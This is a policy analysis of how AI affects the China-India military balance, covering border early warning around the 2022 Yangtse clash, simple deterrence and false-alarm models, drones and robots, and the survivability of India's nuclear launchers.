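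Training data may be the hardest of these problems to solve. During Operation Sindoor, India's brief conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, the Indian army used a model trained on about 26 years of data on the enemy's sensors, including their frequencies, their movements and the units they belonged to. Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni, who ran the army's information systems, claimed in Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) that the model was more than 90% accurate. The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* specifies that the data covered Pakistan's army.

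India has disclosed no comparable record for the PLA. Large Chinese moves across the LAC are also rare, so a model built to predict them can be trained on only a handful of past cases. Joshi (2026), in *AI in Modern Warfare*, writes that India's army, navy and air force have not combined their data, so one service can't check its model's findings against the others' data.

### The Chinese move that India says it predicted

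The best-known claim for Indian warning software came from Lieutenant General Rana, the head of India's nuclear forces, at the February 2026 AI summit. Rana said that while commanding a corps in Arunachal Pradesh he had used AI systems that showed "something was building up" on the Chinese side. RNA Media quotes him as saying, "Finally, we were able to predict the timing of their move." Rana certainly made the claim, since Business Today posted a video of the speech and The Tribune's *AI Impact Summit* reported it, describing the software as low-cost and locally developed.

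The incident was almost certainly the clash at Yangtse on 9 December 2022. Rana took command of the Gajraj Corps, which is responsible for that area, on 21 March 2022, according to ThePrint's *Lt Gen Dinesh Singh Rana assumes charge as GOC of Gajraj Corps*, and handed it over on 31 March 2023. Yangtse is the only large Chinese move publicly known from that period. Joshi linked the incident to Yangtse ten days after the speech, and in August The Week linked a similar remark by Rana to the same clash.

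About 300 Chinese soldiers tried to capture an Indian outpost that normally has 30 men, according to Banerjee, in *34 Indian, 40 Chinese soldiers injured*. Reinforcements from nearby Indian battalions forced them back. The fight injured about 40 Chinese soldiers and 34 Indians, eight of whom the army moved to Guwahati. RNA Media's account of the speech credits the warning with "zero casualties" on the Indian side, which is true only of deaths. Four days after the clash, the defence minister told parliament that there had been no Indian deaths or serious casualties (Singh (2022), in *Translation of Raksha Mantri’s statement in Parliament*).

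The Indian army clearly had some warning, but it need not have come from software. Banerjee's sources said the PLA had doubled its troops facing Sikkim and Arunachal Pradesh by mid-October. Chinese posts were about a kilometre from the Indian one, and Indian soldiers on the ridge could watch the build-up for two months. They also knew what to look for, because the two armies had faced off there in October 2021.

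American intelligence may also have helped. In March 2023 US News reported that Washington had given India real-time details of Chinese positions and strength before the clash. According to Fox News, a source said the Indian troops "were waiting" and credited the American information. White House spokesman John Kirby would not confirm the report (Eastern Eye's *US declines to confirm if it gave military intel to India*).

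These explanations are compatible, since Indian software could have processed American information along with pictures from the ridge. One of The Week's sources says that facial recognition let the Indians identify every Chinese soldier in the area, which would be a real use of AI. But the source is unnamed, and recognising a soldier's face doesn't show when he will attack. The same article contains claims that China used microwave or laser weapons at Yangtse, which the army denied at the time, so its anonymous sources should be treated with caution. Luck also played a part. Deccan Herald reports that one Indian unit was replacing another that day, so both were there.

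Nobody has published the program's name, the data it used, how far ahead it gave the date or how often it had been wrong before. Without that error record, one correct prediction is little evidence that the program works. A program that predicted, every day from early October, an attack for the next day would have been wrong for two months and then right on 8 December.

AI probably helped the army watch Yangtse. The claim that it supplied the timing rests on the word of the general who commanded there, which became public three years later at an event promoting Indian AI. If Rana is right, cheap Indian software was good enough for the job when China was already far ahead in AI. That would be evidence that the gap in chips and frontier models matters little for this kind of warning.

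### Why warning can deter a seizure

Neither army can quickly take a large area while their forces are roughly balanced. Frontier India's *Indian China Yangtse Standoff* argues that an attacker would need surprise and deception to gain a temporary local advantage. That makes a small, quick seizure, or fait accompli, the more realistic danger, and it makes warning valuable.

Suppose a seizure is worth V to the attacker if it succeeds and costs L if the defender stops it. The defender gets timely warning with probability *w*, and warned troops stop the attempt with probability *r*. If unwarned troops never stop it, the attempt fails with probability *wr*, and it pays only if

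(1 − *wr*)V > *wr*L.

This is the earlier test for using force, with the value of leaving things alone set at zero. Rearranging it shows that warning deters once

*w* > V / [*r*(V + L)].

If the attacker would lose as much from failure (L) as it would gain from success (V), and warned troops stop 80% of attempts (*r* = 0.8), the defender needs timely warning 62.5% of the time to deter an attack. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody outside the two governments knows the real ones. If the attacker would lose only half as much from failure as it would gain from success, and *r* is still 0.8, the defender needs timely warning 83% of the time. If V equals L but warned troops stop only half of all attempts, the attacker would break even on average even if warning were certain.

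Roads can therefore matter as much as software. In the year before the Yangtse clash, China built roads and camps that let the PLA reach the plateau much more easily, according to ASPI's *Zooming into the Tawang border skirmishes*. One all-weather road ended within 150 metres of Indian posts on the ridge, and Chinese troops used it on 9 December (Firstpost's *Indian Army continues to hold upper hand at LAC after Tawang clash*). Such a road shortens the time between the first sign of a move and the attack, so an alert that would have been early enough on the old track may come too late. India can offset this by building its own roads and by keeping troops closer to the ridge, as it did at Yangtse.

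For early warning to deter an attacker, the attacker must also know about it. At Yangtse, India's warning helped defeat the attempt but did not prevent it, presumably because Chinese commanders did not realise how much the Indians knew. Rana's speech may have done more for deterrence than the secret software did in 2022, even if it was exaggerated. The Week says there has been no major Chinese transgression around Yangtse since then. This is consistent with the PLA now expecting the defenders to be ready, though the October 2024 arrangement and the thaw that followed could also explain some of it.

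### The cost of false alarms

A warning system that rarely misses an attack can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. In a hypothetical example, India divides the LAC into 100 sectors and software judges each one every day, which makes 36,500 sector-days a year. Five of them contain a real Chinese move. The software detects 95% of real moves and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other sector-days.

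| | Real move | No move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4.75 | 730 | 735 |
| No alarm | 0.25 | 35,765 | 35,765 |
| Total | 5 | 36,495 | 36,500 |

The army would get about two alarms a day, and only one in 155 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 50 to about one in 7,700.

The best argument for a system like Sanjay is that combining sensors reduces false alarms. Suppose the army acts only when two sensors agree, each with the error rates above, and their mistakes are unrelated. False alarms fall to about 15 a year, while the system still detects 4.5 of the five moves on average, so nearly one alarm in four is real. In practice the mistakes would often be related. A snowstorm can cause errors in a camera and a radar at once, and both would register an ordinary troop rotation as a build-up.

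Analysts can dismiss many of the remaining false alarms, but they will also dismiss some real ones, especially after months of quiet. If the software catches 95% of moves and tired analysts act on 60% of those alerts, the army gets timely warning of 57% of moves, below the 62.5% needed to deter in the earlier example. A perfect detector would raise this only to 60%, so the army would gain more from better-rested analysts or a second source to check each alert.

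Acting on every warning isn't a solution either, because soldiers who climb to 17,000 feet twice a day for false alarms will be exhausted when a real attack comes, and the other army will see them moving.

### When warning makes the border safer

Better warning makes the border more stable when it helps a defender stop a seizure of territory and the other side knows it, or when it lets an army tell a supply convoy from an assault force. In time, good sensors could let fewer soldiers watch the same ground, so both governments could send reinforcements home. Basis Point Insight's *Meeting China’s Militarisation of AI* warns that this could be dangerous for India, because China could keep up the pressure with fewer visible troops and still bring more forward quickly. India would then see fewer signs of an attack beforehand.

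Unequal warning is more likely to be provocative. Suppose India has timely warning of 40% of Chinese moves, and China of 90% of Indian moves. With *r* still at 0.8, a Chinese seizure would succeed 68% of the time and an Indian one 28%. China would have more reason to attempt a seizure, and India would find it harder to respond by taking ground elsewhere, as it did south of Pangong Lake in August 2020. An Indian commander who did not expect timely warning might also occupy disputed heights early as a precaution.

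China's lead in satellites makes a surveillance advantage over India plausible, but the clash at Yangtse suggests that this advantage has limits. The PLA had 15 satellite pictures of the ridge a day and still attacked a position whose defenders were ready. Indian troops held the high ground and could see the approaches without satellites. China's advantage would matter more where Indian troops have no such view, or where China uses the same sensors to guide missiles and drones onto Indian posts.

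Responding automatically to alarms would be provocative even if both armies had equally good sensors. If Indian troops moved forward in response to each of the 730 false alarms in the example, Chinese sensors that detected 95% of these real movements would record about 690 Indian advances a year. If Chinese troops also responded automatically, a software error could bring two armed groups face to face on ground that both countries claim.

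Indian officers say they want to keep people in charge. "AI can inform decisions, but only humans can exercise judgment," Lieutenant General Vipul Singhal said at the February summit, according to Business Standard's *Command authority will remain paramount* (2026). But CLAWS, an Indian land-warfare think tank, expects predictive software to help commanders plan "pre-emptive responses". Such a response would be consistent with stable warning if it meant reinforcing an Indian post before an attack, but not if it meant seizing a Chinese position because a program predicted an attack, especially if most of the program's alarms were false.

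Some false alarms can be avoided without AI. Under the 1996 border agreement, each side must tell the other about exercises near the LAC that involve more than a brigade group (about 5,000 soldiers). The force that attacked Yangtse was a small fraction of that size. Requiring notice of smaller exercises and routine troop rotations would give analysts on both sides an innocent explanation to check first. They could not take that explanation on trust, because Indian officials believe that China's 2020 build-up in Ladakh used troops who had been on exercise nearby.

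## Drones, long-range fires and faster command

Once fighting starts, roads, ammunition and altitude matter more than early warning. China had the advantage in most of these before either army bought any AI.

### The balance without AI

China has 16 airfields in Tibet that serve both civilians and the air force. Half of them are close to the disputed border and several are less than 25 miles from it, according to Lalwani. At Lhunze, across from Arunachal Pradesh, China has been building 36 hardened aircraft shelters. B.S. Dhanoa, a former head of the Indian Air Force, sees such shelters as a sign that China is preparing for war. The evidence is ambiguous, because a cautious defender would also build them to protect its jets from a surprise attack.

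Thin air remains a handicap for Chinese pilots. At high altitude, jet engines take longer to start and fighters can't take off with as much weight, while many Indian jets fly from lower airfields with fuller loads. A base as close to the border as Lhunze reduces the problem, because a jet with a short way to fly can carry less fuel and more weapons.

China can also hit Indian bases with missiles. Lalwani, citing the Pentagon's annual reports, says that the Western Theater Command, the PLA headquarters responsible for the Indian border, had four missile brigades in 2020 and nine in 2025. The national total rose from 29 to 47. Some of the five extra brigades may be unrelated to India. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that China has been building missile silos quickly in its west, and silos usually hold long-range nuclear missiles meant for the United States.

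The Chinese army's PCL-191 rocket launcher may matter more in a border fight. Lalwani credits it with a range of 300 to 500 kilometres, compared with at most 75 for India's rocket launchers, so Chinese crews could fire from deep inside Tibet, beyond the reach of Indian guns. China reportedly moved some of these launchers near the border in April 2021. Lalwani also quotes a view that high altitude extends their maximum range "several times", which is hard to believe because a long-range rocket already spends much of its flight above the thick air.

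Chinese reinforcements cross a plateau on roads and railways that China has spent two decades building, while Indian reinforcements have to climb. Nearly everything India sends overland to its north-east passes through the Siliguri corridor, a strip of land 14 miles wide. Abhay Krishna, a retired Indian general, estimates that China is 15 to 20 years ahead in developing the borderlands, according to Tibetan Review's *India warned on China’s Arunachal border infrastructure, settlement-building spree* (2026).

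This difference makes it hard to design a fair withdrawal. If both armies pulled back the same distance, the Chinese could return sooner. ORF's *Schrödinger's Army* (2026) therefore proposes withdrawals based on how long each army would need to return. The two governments have not agreed on such a formula.

India is also building near the border, and opened an air base at Nyoma in Ladakh, 23 kilometres from the LAC, in November 2025, according to Bana in *Tit-for-tat buildup on the LAC*. The journalist Rana (2026) reports in *What IAF's Gajraj landing at Nyoma, the border with China, means* that a year later the air force landed an Il-76 there, a heavy transport aircraft that can bring in supplies when roads are closed. Bana counts some 120,000 Indian troops across Ladakh, Sikkim and Arunachal Pradesh, while ORF gives over 50,000 for each side on the LAC. Bana's figure probably includes units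 farther back.

A retired senior Indian officer claims that the BrahMos cruise missile can reach every Chinese target in Tibet, according to Tibetan Review's *All China targets in Tibet accessible to India’s BrahMos missile* (2026). If so, India is less helpless than the 75-kilometre figure suggests. But hitting many targets for weeks would also require a large supply of missiles, and Lalwani expects India to need time before it can produce them fast enough to offset China's advantage.

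China's forces have weaknesses that a count of launchers doesn't show. They have not fought a war for decades. The US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) says that of the 42 military members who joined the Communist Party's Central Committee in 2022, eight had been removed or placed under investigation by the time it was written. ORF doubts that some Chinese air-defence systems work as advertised. It is also unclear how well Chinese soldiers cope with the altitude. Lalwani calls them acclimatised, while *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* describes chronic mountain sickness and oxygen chambers at frontier posts.

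### The wargame

Lalwani told the US commission in February 2026 about playing in a multi-day wargame almost two years earlier. In the game, a border clash grew into a large conventional war. The Chinese team battered India's forward units, took territory beyond the disputed areas and cut the routes that Indian reinforcements needed. India's rate of air missions in the region fell below 50%, and several airfields were no longer useful for combat. Lalwani credits the result largely to short-range ballistic missiles and long-range rockets, which the Indian team had no effective way to counter.

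Lalwani does not say who organised the game, what rules decided the damage or whether anyone played it more than once. A single game can expose a weakness that planners had missed, such as how few roads lead to the front, but it can't show how likely defeat is. Even if the rules gave both teams an equal chance, China would win a single game half the time. The result also depends on assumptions such as whether runway repairs take four hours or two days.

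The game, in which India loses badly, also supports the testimony's requests to Congress. Lalwani asked for more money for exercises with India, including in Sikkim, as well as military aid that gives India priority, a joint investment fund and looser export controls. Still, anyone can check on a map how exposed the roads and airfields are. Lalwani also acknowledges that most Indian analysts and officials think a large war is unlikely.

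In Lalwani's account of the game, China wins because of its missiles, rockets and geography, and AI plays no part.

### What the PLA means by intelligentised warfare

The PLA divides its modernisation into three stages: mechanisation, which gives an army engines and armour; informatisation, which connects it through digital networks; and intelligentisation, which adds AI to both. Its goal for 2027 is to speed up all three together. The PLA started each new stage before finishing the previous one, which helps explain why it is already writing about AI commanders while still short of experience in joint operations.

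The PLA's main idea for using AI is Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. Sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space would feed a shared network. Software would sort the reports, look for what the enemy's forces depend on, and help a central command concentrate its attack there. For example, a supply depot that serves six Indian battalions would be a better target than any one of those battalions. The US Department of War describes this as a concept for fighting the United States. India would face whatever parts of it the Western Theater Command had received and learned to use.

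The Takshashila Institution reports that Chinese researchers at universities with military ties have adapted DeepSeek's models to combine intercepted messages, satellite images and public information into intelligence reports with recommendations for commanders. It says other Chinese researchers use machine learning to classify radio signals and choose how to jam them.

The first example is little evidence of a gap between the two countries' models, because India can also download DeepSeek's open-weight models. China's advantage would be the data it can give them. It had more than 500 satellites capable of reconnaissance by the end of 2024, according to the US Department of War, and launched 67 that year, more than the 52 in India's entire plan.

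The Takshashila Institution also finds a gap between what the PLA has demonstrated and what it expects AI to do. Chinese military writers often treat AI as a quick way to make up for the PLA's lack of combat experience, an approach that may hide poor training and coordination. They disagree about how far to trust AI. Wang Ronghui, a scholar formerly at a PLA armoured forces academy, accepts that it makes fighting more efficient but argues that winning still takes human initiative and creativity.

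### Exhibited, tested and deployed

Videos of armed robots have made China's progress look faster than the evidence supports. A machine may be exhibited to an audience, tested by soldiers in a drill or evaluation, or deployed, which means a unit has it for everyday work or war.

| Equipment | Best public evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese robot dogs and throwable cameras | Demonstration for Nepali soldiers, September 2024 | Exhibition |
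| Chinese supply-carrying robot dogs | Exercise in Xinjiang, January 2025 | Trial |
| Chinese robots with rifles | Drills in Xinjiang and on the Tibetan Plateau, 2025–26 | Trial |
| Chinese robot with a sound device | Television report on an evaluation in Tibet, April 2026 | Trial |
| Indian unarmed robot dogs | Press report of about 100 in high border areas in 2024 | Deployment |
| Indian loitering munitions | Contracts, August 2026 | Order |
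| Indian drone platoons | New army formations, November 2026 | Deployment, though not necessarily on the LAC |

*Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* goes further, calling China's robots "standing doctrine". Its author, Younten, found at least one event involving them for each major ground formation facing India. In the most demanding, a December 2025 drill in Tibet above 4,300 metres, robots scouted, cleared mines, fired weapons and carried medical supplies. In another, at 5,300 metres, soldiers used a robot dog and drones to practise scouting an enemy barracks.

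These drills show that the PLA is serious about the robots, but not how many it has near the LAC or whether they work outside rehearsed exercises. All of Younten's primary evidence comes from state media and official PLA accounts. Younten acknowledges that the robots' batteries reportedly last less than five hours, and cites a RAND study that found many ordinary units lack the skill and confidence to use autonomous systems.

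Younten describes the sound device on the robot shown on Chinese television in April 2026 as a weapon for flushing out hidden people, but this claim calls for caution. The name "directional sonic weapon" came from Chinese internet users, and the headline of the Chinese article Younten cites puts it in quotation marks with a question mark. According to the headline, the robot was carrying a big loudspeaker that played the charge call to the soldiers. The device may be able to do both, but a loudspeaker that encourages one's own side is a much smaller military advance.

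India's robots are fewer and simpler than China's. They mostly carry supplies and keep watch. In October 2024, the army was still exploring how to arm them against drones.

### India's drones, software and money

In August 2026 India's defence ministry signed two contracts worth ₹1,577 crore for loitering munitions, drones that circle until they have a target and then dive into it. Hindustan Times' *Indian Army to get kamikaze drones worth ₹1,577 crore* (2026) names Tata Advanced Systems and Nibe as the suppliers. The army has also formed Ashni drone platoons, Bhairav battalions for rapid response and Shaktibaan regiments for precision strikes, according to Open Magazine's *Drones, Missiles and Air Defence*. The army hasn't said how many of these units face China.

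India's command software is older and simpler than the systems described in PLA writings, but more of it is in service. Akashteer links the army's air-defence radars and weapons, and the army used it in the May 2025 conflict with Pakistan. The Sanjay surveillance system should similarly link ground sensors and artillery. Lalwani writes that the conflict exposed weaknesses in air defence, long-range strike, communications under jamming and the speed of hitting a target once it is spotted. India is now spending money on all of these areas.

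It is unclear how much of that money goes to AI. The August drone contracts alone are worth nearly 16 years of the Defence AI Project Agency's known allocation, so that allocation is a poor measure of total AI spending. But counting the full value of the contracts as AI spending would be just as misleading, because most of a loitering munition's price covers the airframe, motor and explosives.

Officials say the shortage is one of production. Vipin Yadav, who helps run the defence ministry's start-up programme, warns that having a finished product "doesn't mean we will be able to deliver it in huge numbers", according to Business Standard's *India's armed forces turn to startups to build battlefield tech at speed* (2026). Yadav also wants small models built for particular jobs such as surveillance. The programme offers grants and small first orders, but a naval officer at the event where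 Yadav spoke doubted that grants alone would pay for production lines.

### What AI adds to firepower

AI can help an army find targets faster, use many drones at once and spend less time deciding what to do.

Faster targeting matters most against targets that move. Suppose an Indian gun fires and stays where it is for 15 minutes. A Chinese drone takes five minutes to locate it, staff officers take 15 to confirm the target and assign a launcher, and a rocket takes five to arrive. The rocket lands after 25 minutes, when the gun has already left. If software cuts the staff work to three minutes, the rocket lands after 13 and hits the gun. The Indian crew could respond by leaving after ten minutes, but a crew that moves more often fires fewer shells, and a mountain road has few other places to put a gun. Faster Chinese targeting would therefore weaken Indian artillery even when the rockets missed.

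Finding more targets does little for an army that lacks the ammunition to hit them. If software finds 500 targets a day and the army can fire at 100, finding 1,000 would do little more than improve its choice of what to hit. Lalwani judges that China has larger stockpiles and more factories than India. For that reason, the same software would probably help China more.

Software can make a drone attack more effective by coordinating when the drones arrive. Suppose an Indian post can shoot down four drones a minute. If 20 arrive at a rate of two a minute, the post can stop them all. If software brings all 20 in within two minutes, the post stops eight and 12 get through. A drone that can recognise its target may also finish an attack after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. Altitude and cold still limit how far small drones can fly and how much they can carry.

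Faster decisions fit the PLA's plans for a short war. ORF says the PLA wants to seize the initiative in the first 24 to 48 hours and finish before outsiders can intervene. Saving three hours of staff work matters much more in a two-day war than in a standoff like the four-year one in Ladakh. But software can't shorten the political debate over whether to start a war. Neither army's commanders on the LAC are likely to have the authority to start a missile war on their own, and leaders in Beijing may take days to agree on one.

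### China's advantage with the AI removed

China would keep most of its advantage without AI. The targets that decided Lalwani's wargame were airfields, roads and tunnels, which stay in the same place for decades. Chinese planners can take the coordinates from old satellite images, and a few analysts can check by eye whether engineers have repaired a dozen runways. The plateau, the railways, the longer-range rockets and the Siliguri corridor would also still favor China.

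Without AI, China would lose much of its ability to quickly find and hit mobile guns, air-defence launchers and scattered convoys. Its drones would need more pilots, and its jamming would adapt more slowly. Those losses would matter in a long artillery duel, but would probably not reverse a result that came from closing India's airfields and roads.

Even if India's software matched China's, its rocket launchers would still reach only 75 kilometres. The Indian team in the wargame would have gained more from extra air defences, faster runway repair and a large stock of missiles than from better software.

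### The argument from shifting power

A shift in military advantage can also cause a war, because the side that expects to weaken may prefer to fight while it is still strong. James Fearon set out this logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Promises don't solve this problem, because they don't bind a government that later becomes stronger. India could promise China today that it would never use a future advantage to demand more, but China could not enforce that promise.

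Suppose China would win a war over ground worth V with probability *p*₁ today and a lower probability *p*₂ later. War would cost China *c*₁ and India *c*₂. Fighting today is worth *p*₁V − *c*₁ to China. If China waits, the most that India would concede later to avoid a war is *p*₂V + *c*₂, because beyond that point India would rather fight. No later deal can satisfy China if

*p*₁V − *c*₁ > *p*₂V + *c*₂,

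which is the same as

(*p*₁ − *p*₂)V > *c*₁ + *c*₂.

In words, China's expected loss of bargaining position is larger than both countries' costs of war added together.

Suppose the disputed territory is worth 100 points, and China thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war today but only 55% once India has modernised. Suppose also that war would inflict losses of 20 points on China and 25 on India. Waiting would weaken China's bargaining position by 15 points, far less than the combined losses of 45. Even if AI caused the whole shift, it would have to be more than three times as large to make war unavoidable. Below that threshold, there is a deal both sides would prefer to war, though war could still break out if India refused to offer China good enough terms.

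Lalwani's testimony lists, among China's possible motives, a wish to settle the border by force before Indian modernisation closes the gap. But it also describes China adding to its advantages, which would leave Beijing little reason to hurry. Business Standard's *India's reactive defence spending* (2026) argues that wars and border tensions push Indian defence spending up and that it tends to fall back when they ease. Chinese leaders would also gain by waiting if they expect the present thaw to lower Indian spending.

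The argument fits India better, since it is the weaker side and may be falling further behind. But if India thought its chance of winning would drop from 30% to 20%, it would lose only ten points by waiting, well short of 45. India also mainly wants to hold its positions, and starting a war early would put them at risk. The government appears to be preparing to stay on the border for years. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said in November 2026 that the border had become "more alive" and needed sustained deployment, according to Tibetan Review's *India says ‘more alive’ Tibet-border has meant greater troop and other commitments* (2026).

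China could fear that India is catching up while India fears that China is pulling away, even though they can't both be right, because each government sees its own purges, delays and broken equipment more clearly than the other's. If each thought time favoured the other, a crisis would be much more dangerous than these figures indicate. There is little sign of such a crisis at present.

### Stable, provocative or irrelevant

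The gap in AI-enabled firepower has almost no bearing on whether China would start a large war. China's missiles and roads already give it most of what it would need, and better software would do little to change what deters it, such as the prospect of a long war with a nuclear-armed neighbour while Taiwan remains its priority.

Small seizures are different, because machines can reduce the risk to soldiers. A commander who would hesitate to send 300 soldiers up a ridge might send ten robots and some drones. Younten fears that a robot could fire on an Indian patrol by mistake or after being hacked. The loss of a robot may be less likely to cause escalation, since a government can ignore it more easily than the deaths of 20 soldiers. But if losing machines matters little, commanders will also risk them more often, and sooner or later one will meet a patrol, so the gap is mildly provocative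 in these cases.

The pressure to escalate is greatest in the first hours of a fight that has already begun. Indian gunners who expect Chinese rockets within minutes have a reason to fire before they lose their guns. Chinese doctrine also pushes commanders to act first, and Lalwani cites scholars who warn that doing so could cause the rapid, uncontrolled escalation it is meant to prevent. Shorter decision times leave both governments less opportunity to stop a local battle.

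The two governments could reduce the danger from robots without settling the border. Younten knows of no agreement between them on unmanned systems, and the October 2024 patrolling arrangement did not cover robots. The 1996 agreement already forbids either army to open fire within two kilometres of the LAC. The governments could extend it to ban armed robots from that strip. Neither army would lose much, because neither is known to depend on them there.

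India could also make seizing territory less tempting by giving more of its forward posts cheap drones, since troops crossing a bare slope are easy to see and hit. Building the drones in large numbers would be harder than training their recognition software, and their motors need rare-earth magnets, which India still buys mostly from China.

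## Nuclear forces and the risk of being found

A second-strike force is the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's attack and could be used to retaliate. It deters only as long as the enemy cannot destroy nearly all of it. India protects much of its force by hiding it, and AI is good at finding things in large amounts of sensor data. China's lead in AI could therefore weaken India's nuclear deterrent even if China built no more warheads.

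### Arsenals and doctrines

India had about 190 nuclear warheads and China about 620 in January 2026, according to Kristensen and Korda's estimates in *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. Neither government publishes a total, so analysts estimate it from satellite images, known launchers and estimates of bomb material. By early 2026 India had produced about 730 kilograms (plus or minus 170) of weapons-grade plutonium. At four kilograms per warhead, that is enough for 140 to 225 warheads, according to Eastern Eye's *India has 190 nuclear warheads, potential to produce up to 225*, which reports a September estimate by the Federation of American Scientists.

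China's arsenal is growing much faster. The Pentagon estimated that China had warheads in the low 200s in 2020 and the low 600s in 2024, and expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, consider that growth feasible but note that American intelligence has overestimated China's arsenal before. In 1984 it projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994.

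Most of the new Chinese missiles can reach the United States, China's main nuclear concern, but the DF-26 matters more to India. It has a range of 4,000 kilometres, and China has about 300 launchers and about 100 nuclear warheads for it, according to a table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The missile can also carry a conventional warhead, and an enemy watching a launcher cannot easily tell which kind is on board.

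| | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads, January 2026 | About 190 | About 620 |
| Land-based launchers | 88 | About 775, many without nuclear warheads |
| Warheads possibly deployed in peacetime | A small number, on one submarine | Up to 34 |
| Policy on using them first | No, with an exception for biological and chemical attacks | No, in any circumstances |
| Who can order their use | Political Council, chaired by the prime minister | Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping |

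India's exception to no first use dates from its 2003 doctrine, which allows nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack on India or on Indian forces anywhere. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, adds that the doctrine promises "massive" retaliation for a nuclear first strike. China's published policy has no exceptions, but Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have privately said China might use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces.

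### Why this pair has seemed safer than India and Pakistan

Four months after the Galwan clash, Dalton, Zhao and Gupta (2020), in *After the Border Clash, Will China-India Competition Go Nuclear?*, discussed whether such a fight could lead to nuclear war. Dalton and Zhao thought the risk was very low. Both countries kept nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear attack, and Chinese experts expected the mountains to limit the size of any battle. Chinese strategists worried about the United States and hardly thought about Indian nuclear weapons.

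They worried more about India and Pakistan. Pakistan has short-range battlefield nuclear weapons because it might otherwise lose a conventional war. In a crisis, either country might also fear losing its nuclear weapons before it could use them. Gupta noted that neither India nor China had adopted battlefield nuclear weapons, and that the Chinese bases with nuclear-capable missiles for use against India were far from the LAC.

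Gupta also found an inconsistency in Chinese analysts' views. They argued that Pakistan's military weakness made nuclear war with India more likely, but that India's weakness made war with China less likely. Doctrine and geography explain the difference better. Pakistan has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first, and an Indian advance could soon threaten its main cities, whereas a Chinese advance in Ladakh would threaten no major Indian city.

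Ashley Tellis, who has written at length on Asian nuclear forces, argued in 2022 that China would gain from a nuclear first strike in very few situations, even during a conventional war with the United States (cited in Kristensen and colleagues). China would have even less reason to strike first over a Himalayan valley, where its conventional forces are stronger than India's.

Dalton and Zhao thought the risk was growing, because both leaders had stirred up nationalism and both armies were deploying better weapons and building better roads at the border. Gupta thought the risk had hardly changed. Much of what has happened since supports Dalton and Zhao. China has added missile brigades opposite India, and both countries may now keep some warheads on missiles in peacetime.

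During its May 2025 conflict with Pakistan, India used conventional weapons against air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear roles. Both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional, and they succeeded. But the strikes set a worrying precedent for a large war with China, in which India would have good reason to attack DF-26 launchers that were firing at its airfields. Chinese commanders might interpret this as an attack on their nuclear forces.

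A conventional Chinese attack could also damage India's nuclear forces. SIPRI counts 48 aircraft among India's nuclear launchers, according to ThePrint. If China fired missiles at Indian runways to stop conventional air raids, it would also strand or destroy some of those aircraft. This could happen without AI and without either side intending a nuclear attack.

### How an attacker would search

Fixed bases are easy to find, so India relies on mobile land-based missiles and submarines. An attacker hunting a mobile launcher would start with its garrison, which satellites can photograph in peacetime. Radar satellites would look for large vehicles in any weather. Other satellites and listening posts would pick up radio signals from the launcher's escort. Software would compare these data with earlier exercises, rule out roads too narrow or bridges too weak for the launcher, and rank the places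 where it might be.

The information goes out of date quickly. A launcher travelling at speed *v* for time *t* after its last sighting could be anywhere in an area of up to

π(*vt*)².

A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 5,000 square kilometres after one hour and 45,000 after three. Roads reduce the area to search, and software that uses road data can reduce it further. But frequent pictures matter at least as much. Even at 15 pictures a day, the Chinese rate over Yangtse in 2022, a launcher on a good road could travel more than 60 kilometres between pictures.

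The attacker must then hit the launcher. A ballistic missile fired from 2,000 kilometres away takes roughly a quarter of an hour to arrive, enough time for the launcher to move another ten kilometres. A conventional missile would miss unless the attacker kept tracking the launcher and updated the missile's target in flight.

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and most radio waves. Searchers mainly listen for them, using sonar on ships, on underwater drones and on the seabed. The sonar also picks up waves, whales and merchant ships, so software looks for the faint, regular sounds of a submarine's machinery. Satellites can show when a submarine has left port, so searchers know when and where to start. Basis Point Insight warns that Chinese sonar, seabed sensors and underwater drones could make it harder for Indian submarines to stay hidden. That is a reasonable concern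 about the future, but the article does not show that China can already track them.

In a 2024 report, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, took a similar threat to American submarines seriously and, according to Saalman's summary, suggested mobile land-based missiles as insurance. India is instead adding submarines to a mostly land-based force. Having both makes sense, because a breakthrough in sonar would not make mobile land-based missiles easier to find.

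### How many launchers would survive

Suppose a country has *n* launchers. An attacker finds each with probability *q* and destroys each one it finds with probability *k*. Each launcher is lost with probability *qk*, so the average number of survivors is

*n*(1 − *qk*).

This example uses 60 launchers and a *k* of 0.8. Sixty is a plausible figure for India because it has 88 land-based launchers, and those with the shortest-range missiles are mainly for use against Pakistan. The last column of the table assumes that each surviving missile carries one warhead and that missile defences stop half of these missiles.

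| Chance of finding each launcher | Average survivors | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 46 | 23 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 8 |

Tripling the chance of finding a launcher, from 0.3 to 0.9, costs India 29 launchers on average. Yet an attacker considering a first strike would care more about the worst case. If the losses are independent, so that losing one launcher says nothing about the fate of another, the chance that none survives at *q* = 0.9 is

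(1 − 0.72)⁰ × 0.72⁶⁰ ≈ 3 in a billion.

At least ten launchers would survive about 98% of the time. Even with extraordinary surveillance, China would have to expect nuclear explosions in several of its cities.

 

In that formula, 0.72 is *qk*, the chance of losing any one launcher. The first factor stands for the zero survivors and equals 1.

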